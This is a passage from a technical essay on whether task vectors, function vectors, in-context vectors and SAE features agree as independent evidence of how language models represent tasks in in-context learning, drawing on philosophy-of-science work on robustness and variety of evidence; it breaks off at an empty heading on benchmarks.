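Among the features that survived cleaning, Kharlapenko and colleagues identified a group they call task-execution features. These are active in ordinary text where someone carries out the task, and their activation peaks on the token just before the task is completed. In "hot and cold", the antonym feature activates on "and". Its strongest examples in web text include "import and domestic" and "tropical and temperate". A translation feature activates just before an English gloss, as in "joie de vivre (joy of life)".

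In few-shot prompts, these features are active mostly at the arrows. The researchers summed each feature's activations by token type, and on average 89.8% of the total fell on arrows, 6.5% on output words and 3.2% on input words. They had extracted and optimised the vectors at arrows, so they could expect some concentration there. But cleaning could also have kept features that were equally active on every token, and the percentages rule out that pattern.

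The examples from web text also show that some features capture only part of their task. The feature for the past-tense task is active wherever a past-tense verb is likely to come next, whether or not a present-tense verb came before. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* therefore describes it as closer to "predict past simple next" than to a rule for converting one tense into another, but notes that the web text may have lacked pairs of present-tense and past-tense verbs.

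The antonym feature is similarly ambiguous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, no SAE can reliably separate two features that always occur together in its training data. If opposites in web text nearly always appear in contrasts such as "hot and cold", a single SAE feature could represent both "the opposite of the last word" and "a contrasting item comes next".

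To test what each feature does, Kharlapenko and colleagues added it alone to zero-shot prompts for every task, using 32 word pairs and a single strength chosen in preliminary trials. In their heatmap of the results, most features help exactly one task. Most of the exceptions involve related tasks. For example, translating from English into French, Spanish or Italian involves one general feature for switching into a foreign language, and other features seem to determine which language.

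The heatmap looks tidier than the underlying measurements because the researchers processed them. They rescaled the results separately for each task, so the best feature for a task always gets the top score, even if its effect was small. They also set weak effects to zero and left out features that had little effect on any task. A version without this processing still shows only a few features with a strong effect on each task, so the specificity isn't just due to the processing.

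The effects were much less specific to each task in the opposite experiment, where Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted features at every arrow of prompts with 32 examples. Accuracy often fell on unrelated tasks, and features with no connection to a particular task had substantial effects on it. Subtracting a large fixed amount can push the model into states it never normally reaches, so this is an imperfect test of whether the model needs the feature, though a better one than adding a feature to "fast →". The group concludes that steering alone may not be enough to analyse in-context learning.

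### Task-detection features and the link between the two

They therefore also looked for features that matter while the model works from examples. For each feature, they estimated how much its activation on a given type of token affects the model's predictions in few-shot prompts. The features with the largest effects form a "circuit" for the task, which they tested by removing either the circuit or everything else in layers 10–17.

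Each node in a circuit is a feature on one type of token. Circuits of 500 nodes scored 0.6 on average, on a scale where the model with no nodes kept scores 0 and the complete model scores 1. When removals were limited to layers 11 and 12, about 10–60 nodes were enough. Removing the most important nodes for one task mostly did not harm other tasks, unless the tasks were closely related, such as two translation tasks. So even at the layers where task vectors steer best, the model relies on a sizeable group of features for each task, not just one.

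Execution features had large effects in these circuits, and so did task-detection features, a kind the researchers had not seen before. 96.8% of the detection features' total activation falls on the output words of the examples. In "hot → cold", a detection feature fires on "cold", once the pair is complete, and the execution feature then fires at the next arrow. The label "task detection" can also overstate what a feature detects. In the group's earlier account, the detector for the country-to-capital task is active on capital cities even when the text doesn't mention the country.

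To connect detection features to execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues picked the feature of each kind that steered each task best. They removed the detection features' directions from layer 11 and measured how active the execution features were at layer 12. They held the attention patterns fixed, so the heads still attended to the same positions and only the information they took from those positions could change. Execution features became substantially less active for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its gerund.

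Unlike steering a zero-shot prompt, this intervention removes something the model produced itself, so it supports a step in the use claim that steering can't. However, the experiment measures another feature's activation, not the final answer. The circuit experiments measure performance, but they remove many features at once.

### What is new evidence

The strongest new evidence is that the SAE learned its features without task labels and that those features are active in ordinary prose. For example, an antonym feature fires on "and" in "tropical and temperate", so it does not represent only "antonym after an arrow". This makes it less likely that task vectors contain only the format of few-shot prompts.

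Out of tens of thousands of features, the researchers studied the ones that appeared in a task vector and then improved its steering. These features resemble task vectors and steer like them largely because of how they were chosen, so the similarity can't count as a second, independent discovery. The circuit analysis is a partial exception. It ranks features by their effect in few-shot prompts without using a task vector, but it relies on the same SAEs and tasks.

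Naming features by their strongest examples also risks mislabeling them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 40 features in Gemma 2 9B that were more active on reasoning text and did not respond merely to particular words. A language model tasked with falsifying their labels classified all 40 as confounds. Steering results also support the task-execution features, but their names come from the same kind of inspection.

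Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected features without using a task vector. In Gemma 2 2B, they kept features active at the final token in at least 90% of a task's prompts, across different vocabularies and examples. They then removed these features from the model's activations on prompts it had answered correctly. For translation, removing 14 features from one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 72.9%, while removing 14 random features of similar frequency and strength left it at 98.2%. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all four tasks and all three types of SAE.

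These experiments test more directly whether the model uses the features, but they provide less evidence about which task it represents. Some of the selected features recurred across tasks as different as copying a random sequence and translating a word, so they may reflect ICL in general. Only 3 of the 239 selected features changed the model's output in a consistent direction when removed. That doesn't contradict Kharlapenko's steering results, because a translation feature should favour a different word for each input.

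For antonyms, some evidence doesn't depend on a task vector. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes various prompts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that requests for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. These shared features can't come from one language's wording or from an arrow format. But the prompts name the task in words, so the oppositeness feature could represent the meaning of the word "opposite", whereas in a prompt like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" the model has to infer the task from the pairs.

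## What makes methods independent, and what these methods share

Kharlapenko and colleagues found their antonym feature by starting from a task vector, so the similar effects of the two are unsurprising. Other links between the four methods are harder to see. The argument from agreement requires the methods to be independent, which could mean that different people did the work, that they followed different procedures, or that the procedures would go wrong for different reasons.

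Separate authorship is the easiest of these to establish, but it protects against the fewest errors. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier give several reasons why a source might be unreliable, including a flawed background assumption, a manipulation that introduces errors, and fabrication. Because Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues are separate groups, a bug in one group's code is a poor explanation for their similar results, but a flawed background assumption that both groups made could still explain them.

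Agreement between methods is evidence only to the extent that the methods would be wrong for different reasons. Using different procedures helps more, because a fault in one need not affect the other. But procedures that look quite different can share a faulty step, which will lead them to agree on the wrong answer.

### How different procedures can share a mistake

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods support it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes scientists using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, sets out Wimsatt's argument for this practice. If each of n methods has a probability p₀ of being misleading, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead at once is p₀ⁿ. For four methods that each mislead 30%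 of the time, this is about 0.8%.

The multiplication is wrong if the methods tend to fail together. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, give the example of the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists of the 1950s and 1960s thought they had discovered inside bacteria. One of them, Fitz-James, observed mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes and used several techniques to preserve the bacteria. Biochemists later purified mesosomes and investigated their function. Most scientists now think mesosomes are artefacts, and Stegenga and Menon say Fitz-James's observations all relied on the same technique for preparing the samples.

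Methods that share a doubtful step can also reach a true conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacteria into another, including analyses of its chemical composition, molecular weight and absorption of ultraviolet light. Critics replied that all six analyses used material purified in the same way, which might contain traces of an active protein, and that the chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein. The hypothesis turned out to be basically correct, but the critics had reason to object to treating the six analyses as independent evidence.

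Methods always share some assumptions, and Stegenga and Menon argue that only the controversial ones cause trouble. Two kinds of microscope may both depend on wave optics, but wave optics is too well established to be a plausible source of error. All four extraction methods assume that a model's layers add their outputs to the residual stream, which is harmless because engineers build the models that way. The assumption that a vector represents a task if adding it produces correct answers is much less certain.

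Stegenga and Menon also show that two methods with nothing in common can each support a conclusion that their combined results count against. In their invented murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of these, 60% have blond hair, compared with 40% of the other suspects, and the same percentages have type A blood. A blond hair at the scene is therefore evidence that the murderer is from La Jolla, and so is a drop of type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together are evidence that the murderer is from elsewhere, even though the hair test and the blood test share no doubtful assumption.

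To exclude such cases, Stegenga and Menon propose a condition on the probabilities themselves. Once we know whether the hypothesis H is true, one result should tell us nothing more about the other:

Pr(E₁ and E₂ | H) = Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H)

Pr(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = Pr(E₁ | not H) × Pr(E₂ | not H)

If both equations hold and each result separately favours H, the two results together favour it more than either does alone. Stegenga and Menon concede that experimenters can seldom confirm that the equations hold. They also warn that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without making it probable enough to believe.

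### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach objects that this kind of independence doesn't describe how scientists use varied evidence. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He wondered whether their unusual shape was responsible, but found the same motion in other pollens. He then found it in inorganic powders, including one made from a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited these and other experiments as evidence that the motion comes from within the fluid.

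Brown's experiments were far from independent. They used much the same apparatus and lighting, and a fault in how he suspended the particles could have affected all of them. Schupbach argues that they are convincing anyway because each one eliminated a rival explanation. For example, other pollens also moved, which ruled out the shape of the *Clarkia* grains as the cause.

On this account, a new method adds something if we would expect a positive result under the favoured hypothesis and a negative one under some surviving rival. Changing only the type of powder can therefore be more useful than building a completely different apparatus. In Schupbach's version of the mesosome story, for example, scientists confirmed that mesosomes were artefacts by varying the sample preparation and finding that they did not always appear.

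Stegenga and Menon concede that probabilistic independence falls well short of explaining the special weight scientists give to robust results. But they defend it as a sufficient condition for *some* increase in support, which does not require every convincing case to satisfy it.

Schupbach adds that two explanations can compete even when both could be true. For example, a model might represent the antonym rule, while the vector that researchers extract only makes common adjectives more likely. If this cruder effect fully explains the steering results, they give no reason to believe that the model represents the rule, even though it may.

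### Random errors and systematic ones

Whether varied evidence is better than repeated evidence also depends on how the sources fail. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) report that a single instrument sometimes confirms a hypothesis more strongly than several independent ones do. Their later paper, *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), compares repeated measurements of one consequence of a hypothesis with measurements of several consequences. According to Claveau and Grenier, Bovens and Hartmann model an unreliable instrument as a randomiser, whose answers depend on neither the truth nor its previous answers. Under this model, an instrument that keeps giving the same answer is probably not a randomiser, so the repetition is a reason to trust it.

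In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. A biased source gives the same answer whatever the truth is, so repeating an answer doesn't show that the source is reliable. Under this assumption, Claveau and Grenier prove that two sources whose reliability is independent always give more support than two that are reliable or unreliable together, other things being equal.

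If an extraction method picks up the arrow format of the prompts instead of the task, it will do so every time researchers run it on prompts with arrows. Running it again, or adding other methods with the same bias, won't reveal the problem.

More varied evidence is not always stronger in these models. When Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, less varied evidence was sometimes stronger, but only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier found that this can also happen with sources that are probably reliable, when they test different consequences of the hypothesis. A true hypothesis can lack one of its usual consequences, so positive results for two different consequences may be less likely than two positive results for the same one.

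*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticizes both types of model for assuming that an unreliable instrument provides totally irrelevant information, and offers a model without this assumption. The objection applies to task vectors too, because a vector that encodes only "a French word comes next" is relevant to the task even though it does not contain the translation rule.

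### An illustrative calculation

The effect of a shared confound is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose that each of four methods gives a positive result with probability p = 0.9 if the claim is true and q = 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting all four positive results if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false. With fully independent errors,

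LR = p⁴ / q⁴ = 0.6561 / 0.0081 = 81

Now suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a probability c that one shared confound decides all four results. In that case they all succeed together, with probability q, or all fail together. Otherwise they vary independently as before. The ratio becomes

LR = p⁴ / [c × q + (1 − c) × q⁴]

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The last column of the table starts from a 50% probability that the claim is true.

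| Probability c that the confound decides all four results | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 17.6 | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 81.0% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 68.6% |

A 10% chance of a shared confound cuts the ratio by more than three quarters. The confound would not show up in any one method's record, because each method still succeeds 30% of the time when the claim is false.

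A single method would give a ratio of 3, so when c = 1, four positive results support the claim less than one does. This is because the methods in the example can still fail separately when the claim is true, which makes four successes less likely than one. If the methods always succeeded or failed together, whether or not the claim was true, the ratio would be 3 for any number of methods.

Adding methods that share the same confound doesn't help much. With c = 0.5, the ratio is 4.2 for two methods, 4.5 for three, and 4.3 for four. A fifth method with the same confound would lower it to 3.9, while a fifth that the confound could not affect would raise it to 12.8.

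Agreement between independent methods is also weak evidence if each method would usually succeed even when the claim was false. If each would succeed 80% of the time in that case, four independent successes would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. The prior also matters. Someone who initially gave the claim a 1% chance would reach only 45% after independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81.

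Nobody has measured c for the extraction methods. Its value depends on the claim, since a confound that undermines the rule claim may not undermine the information claim. We can get some idea of it from what the methods have in common.

### What the four methods have in common

The table lists the steps most likely to introduce a shared error. The in-context vector entries follow Brumley and colleagues' version for antonyms.

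| Method | Prompts and tasks | Where researchers read the activations | Restricted to prompts answered correctly? | What they tune or select for correct answers | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | Few-shot prompts; 18 simple tasks | Final token | They describe no such restriction | The layer | Patching into zero-shot prompts |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Few-shot prompts; over 40 simple tasks | Final token | Yes | The attention heads | Adding to zero-shot and shuffled prompts |
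| In-context vector | Pairs of texts, with a correct answer or a random one | All layers, in texts that include an answer | Not applicable, since the model does not have to answer | The strength and the number of pairs | Adding at every token |
| SAE features (Kharlapenko and colleagues) | Few-shot prompts; 23 tasks, 20 of them from Todd's dataset | Arrow tokens | Not part of the cleaning procedure | The layer and the feature weights | Adding to zero-shot prompts |

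**Tasks.** Todd and colleagues' main results are for antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks include a close counterpart of each. In later work the overlap is often deliberate. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from written instructions instead of examples. They kept 50 of Todd's datasets and many of the original settings, including 100 prompts for the averages, 25 for each head's effect, and injection a third of the way through the model. This was sensible, because they wanted to isolate the effect of replacing examples with instructions. But although reusing materials makes studies easier to compare, it also makes them less independent.

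Researchers have also tested the methods on similar tasks. Most turn one word or short phrase into another, and each input usually has one expected answer. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks may need more than one task vector. All the methods could therefore agree because the tested tasks are the ones that best suit a single vector.

Except for in-context vectors, the methods rely mainly on the final token before the answer. The state at this position has to carry anything that affects the prediction. That could include the rule, but also the expected language, whether to use a capital letter, and which words are likely. Todd and colleagues found that the ten attention heads they selected in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the examples. These heads could be collecting information about how inputs relate to answers, or just about what the answers look like. Any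 method that reads from this position may pick up both kinds of information.

Todd and colleagues averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly. This excludes prompts where the model inferred the wrong task, but it also selects for anything else that helps the model succeed. For example, if GPT-J gets antonyms right mainly when the answer is a common word, the average will partly reflect that the answers are common words. Davidson and colleagues kept this restriction and also chose the five instructions that worked best for each task.

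In all four methods, researchers tuned the procedure to make the model give correct answers, then tested the vectors by checking whether it did. Using new words in the test guards against a vector that works only for the words used in tuning, but not against one that produces the right answers without encoding the rule.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, cites the philosopher William Bechtel's point that scientists often calibrate new techniques to existing ones, so agreement between the techniques is not independent evidence. Hendel's and Todd's groups did not calibrate their methods to each other, but both adjusted their methods to the same outcome, which can produce agreement in a similar way.

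### The overlap built into the vectors

Task vectors and function vectors also overlap for a purely arithmetical reason. Writing out all the additions to the residual stream up to layer L gives the hidden state at the final token:

h_L = h₀ + Σ (mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ), summed over layers l = 1 to L

where h₀ is the vector for the token before the first layer, and mₗ and aₗⱼ are the MLP and head outputs, as before. A task vector is one of these hidden states. It therefore already includes the output of every head at or below its layer.

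Now average both sides over the prompts that Todd and colleagues use for task t, and separate out the heads they selected:

h̄_L = v + r

Here v is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads at or below layer L, and r is the average of everything else. If all the selected heads are at or below layer L, v is the function vector. In GPT-J, 10 of the 448 heads then make up v, and r contains all the MLP outputs and the other heads' outputs up to layer L.

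This holds whatever the heads encode. They could carry a rule, a list of likely answers or the prompt format, and the averaged state would still contain them. It also affects what counts as similarity between the two vectors. If v and r are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between h̄_L and v is

cos = ‖v‖ / √(‖v‖² + ‖r‖²)

If r were four times as long as v, for example, the cosine would be 0.24. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 0.24 could look like strong agreement between two methods, even though it would follow from the addition alone. A fair test would be whether the averaged state is more similar to the function vector than to the summed outputs of ten other heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size.

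The overlap is only partial, though. Hendel and colleagues take each task vector from a single prompt with arrows, while Todd and colleagues average over prompts in a question-and-answer format, so the heads' outputs inside a task vector differ somewhat from the averages in a function vector. The task vector also lacks the outputs of any selected heads above its layer. Finally, r can point partly against v and cancel some of it.

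Todd and colleagues' results show that an averaged hidden state can contain the same components as a function vector without having the same effect. On shuffled prompts, adding the averaged state brought GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks to 79.5%, not far below the function vector's 90.8%. On zero-shot prompts, the averaged state reached only 9.5%, compared with the function vector's 57.5%. Adding a complete state duplicates everything the model normally has at that position, which may disrupt its processing. Hendel's method avoids this by replacing the state.

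In-context vectors are less closely connected to function vectors. In the simple version described earlier, the first principal component is a weighted sum of the differences between paired activations, and each difference is a sum of changes in the outputs of heads and MLPs. A head that has the same output on both texts contributes nothing, however important it is in few-shot prompts, so the arithmetic does not guarantee any overlap with a function vector. Task-execution features overlap with task vectors because of how the features are selected, rather than because of the arithmetic.

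### What independence remains

These connections do not make the four methods equivalent. Each rules out some explanations that the others leave open.

A task vector might work only because it replaces the model's state, or because of something peculiar to its one source prompt. Function vectors count against both explanations, because Todd and colleagues average over 100 prompts and add the result to the existing state. Their shuffled prompts also keep the original format and words, so a head that carried only those should have had little effect and would probably not have been selected. But this control affects only which heads are selected, and the vector includes each selected head's whole average output, which may also contain information about the format.

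In-context vectors come from texts without a series of examples, so they make it less likely that the steering effect is specific to the final token of few-shot prompts. But they may encode only that a suitable answer follows. Some SAE features are also active in ordinary prose, which is evidence against the vectors depending on arrows.

None of the methods rules out that a vector makes suitable answers more likely without encoding the rule. If that were so, all four methods should still succeed, because researchers selected or tuned the vectors to produce correct answers and then tested them in the same way. The value of c could therefore be high for this error, even if it is low for errors that affect only one extraction procedure. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, a design from psychology, crosses several traits with several methods to separate what the methods measure from what they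 share.

A more independent method would avoid reading from the final token, select nothing by its effect on answers, and use a test other than steering. Hoang and colleagues' SAE study meets the second and third conditions, but it reads the features at the final token.

Methods that have less in common can be harder to compare. Stegenga points out that techniques with independent assumptions may produce results in different "languages", and researchers then need further assumptions to translate between them. For example, researchers can use an encoder to convert a hidden state into a list of SAE features, but the encoder distorts some types of vector.

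Such methods may also disagree. In Stegenga's example, clinicians inferred from the pattern of outbreaks that influenza spreads by contact, while mathematical models and some animal experiments suggested that it could travel through the air. Stegenga argues that when methods disagree, having many kinds of evidence is "worse than useless", because the variety causes the problem. Hey (2015) replies in *Robust and Discordant Evidence* that agreement across methods still has a role as an aim of inquiry.

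Disagreement between two procedures is easier to interpret when they differ in only one known respect. Davidson and colleagues changed the prompts from examples to instructions and kept the rest of the head-selection procedure as similar as they could. In the models they focused on, only 4 to 7 of the top 20 heads were the same for both kinds of prompt, probably because the form of the prompt changed.

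## Whether the methods agree, and in what sense

Whether Davidson and colleagues' two sets of function vectors agree, despite coming mostly from different heads, depends on what has to match. When researchers say that two extraction methods agree, they could mean any of the following:

- The vectors for a given task point in the same direction.
- The vectors have the same effect on the model's answers.
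- Both methods trace the task to the same heads or layers.
- Both methods get a working vector from the same tokens in the prompt, and fail at the others.
- Both methods succeed on the same tasks and fail on the same tasks.

A match in one respect doesn't guarantee a match in another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two complete representations match in everything they preserve about the input, they also match on any task whose answer depends only on the input. But two representations that match on one task can differ in information the task doesn't require. A test with few possible outcomes, such as whether an answer is right or wrong, is therefore a weak test of similarity.

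### Comparing directions

The usual measure of direction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A high cosine can be misleading if both vectors contain something unrelated to the task. Suppose that two methods each produce an antonym vector. Both vectors contain a common part c of length 3, such as whatever the model adds at every colon. Each also has its own task part of length 1, and the two task parts are perpendicular to c and to each other:

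a = c + t₁ and b = c + t₂

a · b = 3² = 9, and ‖a‖ = ‖b‖ = √(3² + 1²) = √10

cos(a, b) = 9/10 = 0.9

The methods appear to agree almost perfectly, although they have nothing in common in the part that concerns antonyms.

Researchers correct for this by centring the vectors, which means subtracting each method's average vector over many tasks before comparing. If the task parts average out to roughly zero, centring removes c, and the cosine in the example falls to about 0, whereas it would rise to about 1 if the two methods had found the same task part.

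*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* centres its similarity measures because a few dimensions of a model's hidden states can dominate cosine similarity while contributing little to behaviour. Centring needs a reasonable number of tasks, since subtracting the average of only two vectors always leaves two exactly opposite vectors.

A raw cosine can also be too low. Task vectors contain the common part and in-context vectors largely lack it, so the two could look dissimilar even if their task parts matched.

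Cosines can also vary a lot between models. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors with a different purpose, which is to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Two of its methods average differences between activations but use different data. Their vectors had a cosine of 0.80 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 0.26 in the 4-billion-parameter version, and −0.01 in a Qwen model. Vectors trained by optimisation were almost perpendicular to both kinds of averaged vector, yet had comparable effects on behaviour.

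In the same study, vectors from a single method were much more alike across different cues in the prompt. This is a warning sign in the multitrait-multimethod design. If one method's vectors for different targets are more alike than different methods' vectors for the same target, the method may be affecting the vectors more than the target does.

Extraction procedures do agree in some simpler settings. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies a small transformer trained on a known set of tasks. The main procedure averages the hidden states for each task. A version of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the tasks, and a form of PCA gave the same results. Random vectors of the same length failed every test, so the tests were not trivially easy to pass. But all the procedures used activations from the same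 layer of the same model, so their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on the final statistical step.

### Comparing effects

Most comparisons of effects use accuracy, which can hide differences. If two vectors each let a model answer 50 of 100 queries correctly, they might work on the same 50 queries or on entirely different ones.

Kwon and colleagues propose a finer measure. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer when it has a vector with those it gives when it has examples in the prompt:

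d = average over queries of KL(P_examples ‖ P_vector)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Kwon and colleagues extracted each type of vector several times, using different examples. The extractions that best reproduced the model's behaviour with examples were usually also the most accurate. Kwon and colleagues compared each type of vector with in-context learning but not with the other types, though the same formula could be used for both comparisons.

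Todd and colleagues' comparison of function vectors with averaged hidden states shows how much the choice of test matters. In GPT-J, the averaged state gave 78% of the function vector's improvement on shuffled prompts, but only 8% on zero-shot prompts. Someone who ran only the shuffled test would have concluded that the two vectors do nearly the same thing.

The accuracies fit two explanations. The averaged state may contain enough information to supplement the clues in a shuffled prompt but not to replace them. Or adding a complete state may disrupt the model more when the prompt contains few clues.

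### Which tokens yield a working vector

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether task vectors can also be extracted at tokens other than the last. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and prompts with "Q:" and "A:" on successive lines. For each of 14 simple tasks, they used Hendel's procedure to extract a task vector at the final colon and at each of the other tokens that every prompt shares: "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A". They patched each vector into the matching token of a zero-shot prompt, searching for the best layer each time.

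For most tasks, only the state at the final colon gave a working vector, and states from the other tokens had almost no effect. Yet a simple classifier could identify the prompt's task from the state at any of these tokens with near-perfect accuracy. It also did well on nine list tasks with the same vocabulary, so it wasn't just detecting French words or country names.

The information and steering claims therefore do not always hold together within a single prompt, but the two kinds of result are still connected. Li and colleagues trained a classifier only on tokens other than the final colon, then applied it to that colon. It identified about 75% of the tasks that involve rearranging or selecting from lists, compared with about 6% for guessing. It identified all of the other tasks.

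Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with function vectors in Qwen3 models, selecting heads separately for each task and each token. These vectors also worked mainly when they came from the final colon. Li and colleagues conclude that the two methods extract similar kinds of representation.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes its answer at the final colon. A vector injected there can affect the answer directly, but one injected at "Q" can affect it only through attention. When Li and colleagues patched the state from the colon after "Q" into the *final* colon instead, performance partly recovered on some tasks. So the positional pattern depends partly on where researchers inject the vector, and both methods inject it in the same place.

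In Gemma 3, the methods disagreed. Task vectors worked, but Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to make the models perform tasks without examples. They suspect that the function vectors were too small relative to Gemma 3's residual stream, which grows through the layers. If so, rescaling the vectors might help, but until someone shows that it does, the evidence that the two methods agree about token positions comes only from Qwen3.

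The methods also shared some failures. In two tasks, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. Gemma 3 models were much more accurate on these tasks with 32 examples than with none, but their task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Function vectors also had difficulty with these tasks in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector at one layer may not capture. But two tasks that don't require counting, translating English into French and choosing the first of five words, were also hard to transfer in Qwen3.

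Both methods also had trouble with sequences of different tasks, where a vector from the final colon often covered only the next step. When a prompt asked for an antonym and then the company that makes a product, for example, the vector usually produced only the antonym. Representations for the later steps formed at the commas between the answers. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, patching in the state from the matching comma gave the next answer 45.5% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the state came from the colon.

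Where task vectors form also depends on a model's training. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as linear regression. Task vectors appeared at the output tokens when inputs and outputs directly followed one another. With a separator between them, like the arrow in Hendel's prompts, the researchers found no evidence of task encoding. They suggest that large language models use the arrow's meaning as an anchor for summarising the task, while a small model trained only on numbers would not. Agreement about the final token may therefore reflect how language models use punctuation as much as how they represent tasks.

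### Choosing heads without measuring the answer

Every comparison so far involves at least one vector that researchers selected or tuned for its effect on correct answers. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella come closest to avoiding this problem. As described earlier, they take a head's average output on a task's prompts and subtract what it usually contributes at a colon. They select the ten heads with the largest difference, called the deviation, without checking whether those heads help the model answer, whereas Todd's method selects heads by their AIE.

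Adler and colleagues also inject the deviations themselves rather than the average outputs. To separate the effect of selecting heads from the effect of building the vector, they tested all four combinations on Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. For each of six tasks, they extracted vectors from 20 word pairs and tested them on 40 others, repeating this with three splits. They used the same injection layer and strength, chosen in advance, for every combination. The table gives zero-shot accuracy, with margins of error of about 3 to 9 points.

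| Task | Heads in common, out of 10 | AIE heads, average outputs | AIE heads, deviations | Deviation heads, average outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2 | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital cities | 2–3 | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 3 | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 2 | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 2–3 | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
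| English to French | 2 | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Two random sets of ten heads would have about 0.5 heads in common, so an overlap of two or three is above chance but small. The AIE heads are mostly in layers 12–15, while the deviation heads are mostly in layers 6–9. The same AIE head ranks first for all six tasks, but the deviation heads vary more between tasks. This variation isn't just noise, because at least seven of the ten deviation heads stayed the same when the word pairs were changed.

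The effects don't match consistently either. Both sets of heads produce good antonym and past-tense vectors, but only the AIE heads work for capital cities, and only the deviation heads do reasonably well at translation. The best vector for a task usually combines one method's heads with the other's way of building the vector. For example, the AIE heads' deviations reach 82% on antonyms, more than either method alone.

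Some of these results depend on how the vectors are injected. When Adler and colleagues added each head's vector at that head's own layer instead of the sum at one layer, the result for the AIE heads' average outputs rose from 7% to 53% on currencies, and the result for the deviation heads rose from 1% to about 20% on capital cities. But AIE heads still did much better on capitals and currencies, and deviation heads on translation, so the injection method doesn't explain the main differences.

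The methods agreed much better in GPT-J. Adler and colleagues' selections included seven of Todd's original ten heads for antonyms, five for capital cities and four for the past tense. Accuracy was almost identical whichever heads and vectors they used, at 84–86% for antonyms, 76–77% for capitals and 97–100% for the past tense. With ten random heads, accuracy was at most 1%.

We can judge whether an overlap of four to seven heads is high by comparing it with how well the AIE method reproduces its own selection. When Adler and colleagues ran that method on each task separately, they recovered seven, eight and seven of Todd's heads. Selecting heads by deviation therefore matched Todd's list as closely as repeating Todd's method did for antonyms, but less closely for the other two tasks.

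This is the best evidence that function vectors in GPT-J don't depend on selecting heads by their effect on the answer. But both selections still use few-shot prompts and activations from the final colon, and both are evaluated with the same steering test. Their equal accuracy may also come mainly from the heads they have in common. Injecting only the heads on which they differ could test this.

Adler and colleagues conclude that the methods are interchangeable where the task signal is strong and fail in different places where it is weak. That fits the results for GPT-J but not those for capital cities in Gemma 2. There, ranking heads by deviation had a 1% success rate, even though the other selection's 91% suggests that the signal was strong.

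The disagreement in Gemma 2 doesn't rule out a task representation. Heads in layers 6–9 may collect information that later heads turn into a form the rest of the model can use. If so, injecting at either stage could work for some tasks, but "the heads that represent the task" would not be a well-defined set, and each method's list of heads would depend on its search procedure. Concept vectors use heads chosen by yet another criterion, which is whether their activations group prompts by concept.

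### Benchmarks of several methods

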